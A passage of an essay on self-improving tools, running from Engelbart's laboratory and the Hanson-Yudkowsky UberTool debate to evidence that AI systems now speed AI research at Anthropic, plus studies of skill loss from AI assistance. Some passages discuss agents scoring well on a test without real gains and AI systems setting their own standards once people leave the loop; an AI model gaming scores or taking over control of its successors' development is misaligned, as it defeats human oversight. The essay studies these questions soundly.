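That is an impression rather than a measurement, partly because of the laboratory's methods. Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects. By 1962 he thought that real gains would be obvious, and that more careful science could wait unless a year or so passed without any. This was sensible for a small group in a hurry, but it meant the evidence for structured text was largely the group's own experience. People who disliked it at first came to prefer it, but their preference doesn't show how much sooner the group finished the next version of the system.

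### The UberTool company

Hanson brought up Engelbart in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving each other. The company spends millions improving them, concentrating on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive, and keeps the main results secret. Once its costs are low enough, it emerges and takes over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

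Hanson thought Engelbart had been well placed to try something similar. Soon after the computer was invented, Engelbart saw that computer tools could improve each other and foresaw what many of them would look like. He also led a skilled team for years. Engelbart never suggested that the team might take over the world, as Hanson acknowledged, and he published his work. But if short loops between tools are so powerful, his head start should have given him a bigger advantage than it did.

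Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. If Hanson is right, people outside the laboratory supplied essential insights that its own staff couldn't, however good the staff's tools were.

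A reader commenting under *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* gave a more ordinary reason to expect UberTool to fail, arguing that it invests far too much in productivity and too little in growth. A bakery that spent all its money on better ovens and none on selling bread would have the same problem. The reader also thought UberTool was too small to do the research it needed. Engelbart's laboratory had sponsors instead of customers, so its improvements didn't directly pay for the next round, and the cycle of improvement stopped when the sponsors left.

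### The part of thinking that tools don't reach

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had helped with the wrong part of the work. People can observe and control some of their thinking, such as their choice of words, but much of it happens out of sight. Hardly anyone can explain, for example, how they imagine an apple upside down, though they do it easily. In his view, Engelbart overestimated how much of thinking happens in the visible symbols, a common mistake in early AI research.

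Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with invented figures about cutting and pasting text, which Engelbart was enthusiastic about. If Engelbart expected it to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real improvement would be 2%, because the writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper.

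A tool can encourage the wrong work. Yudkowsky met a science-fiction author who went back to the typewriter because a word processor made it too easy to keep revising.

Engelbart's other mistake, according to Yudkowsky, was to picture users as clever as himself. A mouse doesn't make an average user capable of inventing the mouse, and adding more people doesn't necessarily make up for the lack of a designer who is. Yudkowsky's example is the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which took 43 people more than a year and still wasn't very good.

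Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was the part of the improvement that people could reinvest in still better tools. He illustrated this with an optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes it run faster without changing what it does. Compiling its own code might make the compiler 50% faster, but doing so again gains nothing, because the compiler applies the same optimisations, only more quickly.

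Yudkowsky worked out an exception. A compiler may have more tricks than it has time to try. If its first pass makes it 20% faster, it can try 20% more of them on the next pass. Assuming the benefit grows in proportion, the compiler is then 24% faster than the original, and 24.8% faster after another pass, but it never quite reaches 25%. The loop has a gain of 0.2, so the improvements still die out.

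The compiler is a good warning against treating a single speed-up as a loop, but people with new tools can change the task, which a compiler can't. Yudkowsky's calculation leaves out such changes, though Engelbart expected most of the benefit of his imaginary typewriter to come from new ways of composing rather than from time saved on retyping.

A tool can also help people make better use of hidden abilities without changing them. Writing the digits in a square did this for players of Norman's game of 15, and an outline on a screen might do it for a programmer looking for a bug in a long program.

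The hidden-labour argument shows that time saved on typing is a poor measure of how much a tool helps inventors, but it doesn't show that the help is small. Engelbart and Yudkowsky disagreed about what holds people back. Engelbart argued in his 1962 report that a person's intellectual effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited", so better organisation could achieve a great deal. Yudkowsky thought that the tools didn't help with the hard creative work, and that improving that work substantially would probably require rewiring the brain.

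Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky would call only changes to mental architecture "recursive". Many important innovations have enlarged the range of things people can deliberately change, and each addition creates more ways to improve everything else. If Hanson is right, a better lathe is as much a part of the recursion as a better way of thinking.

### A small group in a large world

Yudkowsky had another argument, which doesn't depend on how thinking works. Suppose a group's tools make it 50% more productive, and it uses that gain to get a further 10%, and then a further 1%. Its productivity rises to 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.67 times what it was, so a group of 30 people can now do the work of 50. But if the outside world has 30,000 people working on the same problems, a thousand times the group's size, the group is still far behind.

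The group also depends on what those other people produce, as Engelbart's laboratory did for its computer and electricity. Suppose that out of every 100 units of progress a group uses, it creates only one. If it improves its own work by 50%, it creates 1.5 units and the total rises to 100.5, a gain of 0.5%. Even if the group became ten times as productive, the total would rise only to 109.

The 1% is another illustrative figure. It is probably too low for Engelbart's software, since his group wrote its own editing programs and several of its own programming languages, but the group presumably made almost none of its hardware. In either case, closure this low would be enough to explain why the laboratory didn't pull ahead, even if its tools greatly improved the thinking of everyone in it. The laboratory's fate is therefore only weak evidence about how much a tool can improve a toolmaker, though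 it is good evidence that small teams shouldn't expect to advance faster than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought the outcome could be different if the tool were a mind, because it might take over more and more of the work the outside world had been doing.

### Where the loop may have gone

Perhaps the loop did take off, but across the whole computer industry. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* states that the industry unknowingly spent 20 years implementing ideas that Engelbart first demonstrated in the 1960s. Programmers routinely use one programming language to write another, and engineers use computers to design the chips for new computers. An industry that makes its own chips, software and design tools has much higher closure than a laboratory with 12 screens. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse took over the world, but described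 this as a broad, slow process that became part of ordinary economic growth.

In 2002 Engelbart praised fifty years of progress in computing, but thought that most of the benefit he had hoped for, from groups solving hard problems together, had still not arrived. He blamed the market, especially the demand for products that beginners find easy to use. A tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, but it is a poor choice for going far. He was disappointed to learn that a major search website had decided not to offer more powerful tools because people in user tests found them difficult. In the terms of his 1962 report, the industry copied the artifacts but left out much of the language, methodology and training, which would mean that the world never tried the complete system.

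A problem with this defence is that the laboratory itself had the training and methods, and strong reasons to use them, yet Hanson saw no sign of radical productivity there. The test was short, however, because the full version of the system was only just starting to work in 1968, a few years before most of the money ran out.

The other problem comes from one of Engelbart's own examples. Mosaic, an early web browser, could do much less than the electronic document viewers that companies were selling for as much as $50 per user. But it was free and could reach information anywhere on the web, so it had a huge effect within a few years. Engelbart told this story to show that markets misjudge new ideas. It also suggests that a simple tool with many users can contribute more to a loop of improvement than a powerful tool used by a few experts, which is close to what Hanson believed.

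An experiment could separate these explanations. Two similar teams of programmers would try to improve their own tools. Both would have ordinary software, but one would also get months of training in something like Engelbart's full system. The experimenters would time several rounds of improvement. If the trained team gained a lead in the first round that never grew, its training would have worked like the compiler's single speed-up. If the lead grew with each round, Engelbart would have been right that people need the methods as well as the machines.

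The laboratory's own files might provide a rougher answer. The researchers aimed to keep all their plans, programs and reports in the computer. If enough of these records survive, a historian could compare how long similar changes to the system took before and after each major improvement.

In the computer industry, the number of engineers grew along with the quality of their tools, so fast progress doesn't show how much the tools contributed. It would help to compare companies that got a new chip-design program early with similar companies that got it late. If the early ones were also quicker to produce the next design program, and their lead kept growing, that would be evidence of a strong loop.

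Taking a tool away, as in the brick experiment, shows how much people depend on it, but not how much the next improvement will help them. Likewise, the fact that nobody could design a modern chip without a computer shows only that chip designers depend on computers.

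## AI systems that help to build AI systems

In Maudslay's workshop and Engelbart's laboratory, tools did much of the work, but a person had to think of each new tool. AI systems now supply some of the ideas too. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

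Suppose an improvement takes a researcher ten days, eight to think up and two to type. A tool that only types can save two days at most, which is why Yudkowsky expected so little from cutting and pasting. A tool that also does half of the thinking can save six. It makes ideas easier to buy too, because a company can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow, whereas it can't copy its best researcher. The loop's closure rises because some of the ideas that used to come from outside it now come from within.

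### Once round the loop

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic chose which figures to publish, and it sells the product those figures describe.

Choosing a question is the step people have delegated least to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. By May 2026 Claude could do the first two kinds of task, but it was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

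Researchers also constantly make smaller choices about what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

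Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, so this result isn't evidence that the models have better judgment than a researcher. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, a model would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher went wrong in at least about two-thirds of all decisions.

AI has taken over writing code more completely than any other step. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since counting lines measures quantity and not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as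 good by the following spring. Staff had mostly moved to directing and reviewing the work.

AI also runs experiments well when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing all correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would speed up 52-fold, but the comparisons between the models and with the researcher are fair.

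In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

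The next step is judging results, which includes deciding which ones to trust and when an approach won't work. Anthropic lists both among the things people still do better than AI. AI does part of the checking, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

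In the final step, training the next model, AI helps mainly by keeping the training systems running. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. People still decided what the model should be good at, and other companies still supplied the chips.

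Anthropic has tried to summarize all five steps in one number, although no single number describes them all. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This is far below the 80% for code, roughly as one would expect if typing had been the easiest part to hand over. The 26% also depends a lot on what counts as leading. Anthropic published it as part of a proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and what computing power is used for.

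*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast is reasonable if the remaining tasks are like the ones AI has already taken over, but the last tasks will take longer if companies hand over the easy ones first.

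### How long a task AI can finish

The time horizon is a measure that doesn't depend on Anthropic's own accounting. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then found the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person four hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

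In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic reports that horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

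An AI model that fails at half of its research tasks can still be very useful if a reliable test catches the failures, but it can be close to useless if nobody can tell when it has failed. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row. If nobody checks the steps, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. If a test catches each failure and the model tries again, it needs two attempts per step on average and finishes the project nearly every time.

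Ordinary work often lacks such a test. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that top its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools of early 2025 are now long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how today's agents affect speed. The gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason for a company to distrust surveys that ask its researchers how much AI helps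 them.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought that report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

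Even an accurate estimate of hours saved can overstate the value of the work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody was going to spend four years on it. The company gained whatever the fixes were worth, which might be much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

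### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

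METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combination of many test scores that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

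When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Faster AI progress could have several causes, and only some of them involve AI helping to build AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A single good invention can speed up a whole field even if AI did not help to make it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted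 for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help.

Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So the public evidence supports the claim that progress sped up, but readers largely have to trust METR that AI was the main cause.

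There is some reason to trust METR's account over Anthropic's. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That is close to the doubling that Anthropic itself set as the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from that summer's models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

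### From the pace of progress to the speed of researchers

If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into its training and how efficiently the software uses that computing. Researchers improve only the software. Suppose software used to account for 60 of every 100 units of progress. If the growth of computing hasn't changed, computing still supplies 40 units, so software has to supply 160 to reach 200, about 2.7 times as much as before.

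Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to the square root of labour and the square root of computing. In this model, researchers have to work about seven times as fast to make software progress 2.7 times faster without more computing. Her own range for this speedup is 4 to 9, but she thinks today's figure may be about 10 because the faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

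How much faster researchers must work to double overall progress is very uncertain, however. Anthropic once estimated that it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that at about a 40-fold speed-up and disputes it, guessing that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. With estimates ranging from 5 to 40, nobody can safely infer researchers' speed from the pace of progress, or the reverse.

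A doubled pace also doesn't show that the gain is above 1. Yudkowsky's compiler gave a single speed-up and then nothing. Cotra's point about easy ideas has some force here, since the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. But a loop that holds steady at double speed does not keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

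### What a score leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that can be scored, and Tom Reed argued in 2026 that this is the work automated research improves. His objection is a form of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An agent can try a thousand ways to make training code faster because each one can be timed. Judging whether a research question was worth asking is much harder, so the loop has less feedback on that kind of work.

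Testing many changes can also produce a better score by luck. Suppose an agent tries a thousand worthless changes, and chance typically moves each test score up or down by about a point. The best of the thousand will seem to gain about three points, but the gain will vanish on a new set of questions. A person who tries five changes has far fewer chances to be misled this way.

In the supervision project, the agents closed 97% of the gap on the problem they worked on, but the result held up poorly on full-scale models. They may have learned more about scoring well on that particular test than about supervision. The same concern applies to METR's estimate, because it measures progress by test scores and covers only well-specified tasks.

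Some scores, though, measure exactly what people want. Code that passes every check and runs twice as fast leaves more computing power for other work. AI may also be improving at work that is harder to score. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though another Claude judged the results. The company also argues that AI research seldom advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design that current leading models use, arrive years apart, and between them researchers build something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, a loop that improves only what can be scored could improve AI a great deal before it needed a new idea, though possibly in a direction that nobody would have chosen.

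### What it costs to check an improvement

Improving an AI system involves making a change and checking whether it helps. Suppose a change takes eight days to make and two to check. If AI makes it instantly, the total drops from ten days to two, so the work goes five times faster. Further improvement in the AI's ability to make changes won't speed up the work, because checking still takes two days. This limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people trust the AI's changes less and spend four days checking each one, the work goes only two and a half times faster than without AI.

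At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Similarly, in computer security, Mythos Preview helped to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, faster than people could patch them.

One remedy is to have AI do the checking, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewer. This works well for crashes, which everyone can recognise, but less well if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author, as two copies of one model might.

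Experiments also require computing that no reviewer can eliminate. Chance errors in an average shrink only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. If the large improvements come first, each later one takes more computing to confirm. Some changes that work on small models fail on large ones, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large model.

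None of this stops the loop, but it affects which companies go fastest. A company that skips the checks will appear to be ahead until an error it missed turns up in a later model.

### Who is the self in self-improvement?

Salvaggio doubted that a system is improving itself if people decide what counts as an improvement. He has a strong case under AISI's definition of "recursive self-improvement", which covers only full automation, in which nobody has to intervene. In 2026, people still chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules.

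It is also somewhat unclear what improves. A Claude model that helps to train its successor stays the same, and the successor is a different model that may replace it. The "self" in "self-improvement" seems to refer to a line of models, or to a company with its staff, chips and software, more than to any one system.

The best reply is that the loop doesn't need a self. Its speed depends on the gain, which is whether a better model makes the next improvement come sooner, and the closure, which is how much of the work the loop supplies. Neither depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. People can also provide a signal with little effort. Somebody wrote the rules for Anthropic's speed test once, and every attempt since then has been scored by its time. Similarly, living things improve by natural selection, although their surroundings set the standard.

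The reply answers the objection about speed but not the rest of it. Whoever writes the scoring rules decides what "better" means in every later round, even long after they have stopped checking. If people set the standard, they keep some control over where the loop goes, provided that the standard is a good one. If the AI systems set it as well, that gives an uncomfortable answer to Salvaggio's question.

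### Assisting the toolmaker and replacing the toolmaker

Engelbart compared his computers to bulldozers, but he counted artificial intelligence as automation. An agent that receives a vague complaint, finds the fault and repairs it looks more like automation than like a bulldozer. But a person chose to start it, wanted the fault repaired and can turn it off. In that respect it resembles a dishwasher, which people call an appliance even though it works while its owner is out.

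One way to tell whether something is still a tool is to ask whether its next version would be built if the people left. A slide rule would never improve without people to redesign it. The agents in the supervision project would have kept proposing and testing ideas for a while, but somebody had given them the problem, and they had no influence over what the next Claude would be. By this test, the systems of 2026 are tools that can work unattended for a long time. A system that chose the problems, judged the results and trained its successor would be a replacement for the toolmaker.

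The distinction between tools that assist people and tools that replace them doesn't match the distinction between thinking and strength. Most tools for thinking only assist. A shopping list, a slide rule and an outline on Engelbart's screen all leave the inventing to a person, just as a lathe does. Some tools for strength replace people completely, such as the engine that took over from an apprentice at the hand wheel, but the apprentice wasn't inventing anything. Only a cognitive tool could replace someone who thinks of new designs, because it would have to do that thinking, and hardly any cognitive tools come close.

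If there is a difference in kind, this is a better place to look for it than the boundary between pencils and crowbars, though companies can approach it gradually. Suppose AI does its part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If people do half of the work, research goes twice as fast. If they do a tenth, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do a hundredth, a hundred times. These are all differences of degree. But once people do none of the work, they no longer limit the pace, which depends instead on chips, electricity and the time it takes to train a model. On Adler's account, that would be a superficial difference in kind, like the one between hot water and steam.

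## What happens to the toolmaker's own skill

As long as people choose the problems and judge the results, an improvement loop depends on how well they do both. If their tools make them less skilled, the loop damages one of its own inputs. Plato described a danger of this sort from writing in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC.

### The charge against writing

Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented arithmetic, geometry, dice and letters. Theuth promised King Thamus that letters would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expected the opposite, because he thought people who trusted in writing would stop practising their memory. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he tells Theuth that he has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding".

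Thamus added that readers would pick up many things without instruction, and so seem to know a lot while remaining mostly ignorant. This charge is separate from the one about memory, because someone can have a bad memory and know it. He also thought Theuth was the wrong person to judge writing. In his view, the inventor of an art is not the one who can tell whether it helps or harms its users, and Theuth was as fond of letters as a father is of his children. Engelbart's laboratory was in a similar position when it judged from its own experience that its software worked.

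Although Socrates criticized writing, he thought it could remind people of what they already knew, and that a wise man might reasonably store up notes for his old age. On this view, a book that is harmless to an expert can be bad for a beginner.

People often cite this passage to show that worries about new tools are silly, since hardly anyone now regrets the invention of writing. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher grants that books have been enormously beneficial and thinks they mostly changed what it was important to remember. But he doesn't think this guarantees that the next tool will turn out as well. Thamus may also have been right that writing would weaken memory but wrong about its value, since it could have made people worse at reciting long poems and still have been well worth having.

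### Taking the tool away

In Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, proposed judging tools by how well people perform once they no longer have them. Expert users of an abacus can put it aside and work with a mental picture of it, so the abacus has made them better at arithmetic. Krakauer calls such tools complementary, and he thinks slide rules and maps can work the same way. He calls calculators and satellite navigation competitive. They improve what people can do, but without them "we are no better than when we started".

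In his more careful definition, Danaher describes a competitive tool as one whose users end up no better "and possibly worse". Those are quite different outcomes. Someone who uses a calculator may learn nothing from it but still be able to do all the sums he could do before, or he may lose the ability to divide in his head.

Whether a tool seems to reduce skill also depends on the comparison. Suppose two pupils can each solve four problems out of ten. A month later, the one who practised alone can solve seven, and the one who used a calculator can still solve four. She is no worse than before, but she can solve three fewer problems than she could have with practice. Most experiments compare people who used a tool with people who didn't, so they detect missed learning more often than a decline in existing skill. Both count as skill loss here.

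Danaher doubts that two classes of cognitive tools are enough. He thinks much better with a pen and notepad than without, and he can't replace them with imaginary ones, but they don't do his thinking for him. He suspects that cognitive tools lie along a spectrum.

### Mathematics with and without a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third without AI.

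The ordinary chatbot raised students' marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with hints by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch.

The hints largely prevented this harm, but they didn't raise test scores. The tool more than doubled students' performance during practice, yet KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that their test scores only matched those of students who practised alone.

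Other experiments have found a gain. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 participants, those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those who got no help. Their gains did not differ statistically significantly from those of participants who got help written by human tutors. A chatbot can evidently teach mathematics, provided that students use it to learn and not just to finish the work. A better model may not change that. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though the later one is better at reasoning.

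### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own and gave up more readily after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the others.

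This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which the chatbot could solve for anyone who asked. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to keep. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89%, and the AI group skipped more.

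The participants had probably missed some practice, and some had become less willing to try, since fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. They could also skip problems without losing pay, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

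In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. The hints may not have caused this difference, because people who had the chatbot but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had one. It's hard to see how an unused chatbot could have caused that. More likely, the people who chose to use it less were keener or abler in ways the short pretest didn't pick up, and the same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

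### Programmers learning a new library

These were students and members of the public, who would not be building AI tools themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, looked at people closer to the toolmaker. It asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

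The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and they weren't significantly faster. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The biggest gap was in questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

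| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
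| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the table doesn't show that anyone would reach 86% by copying the two people at the top. But people using the same assistant learned very different amounts, so Krakauer's labels seem to fit ways of using a tool better than the tools themselves, much as Vygotsky thought an object became a psychological tool through its use.

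The experiment lasted about an hour, so it didn't measure what happens to a programmer who delegates for five years, or to one who learns Trio badly at first and then learns it properly a month later when something breaks.

### Endoscopists after the AI arrived

Experienced professionals have a skill to lose, so studying them is a better way to test whether skill fades. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One measure of how well doctors perform colonoscopies is how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

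The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it.

Other explanations are possible. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland also suspended a national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the examinations under study, up from 795 before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

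Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than before they had it. The software may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or something else, such as busier clinics, may have lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

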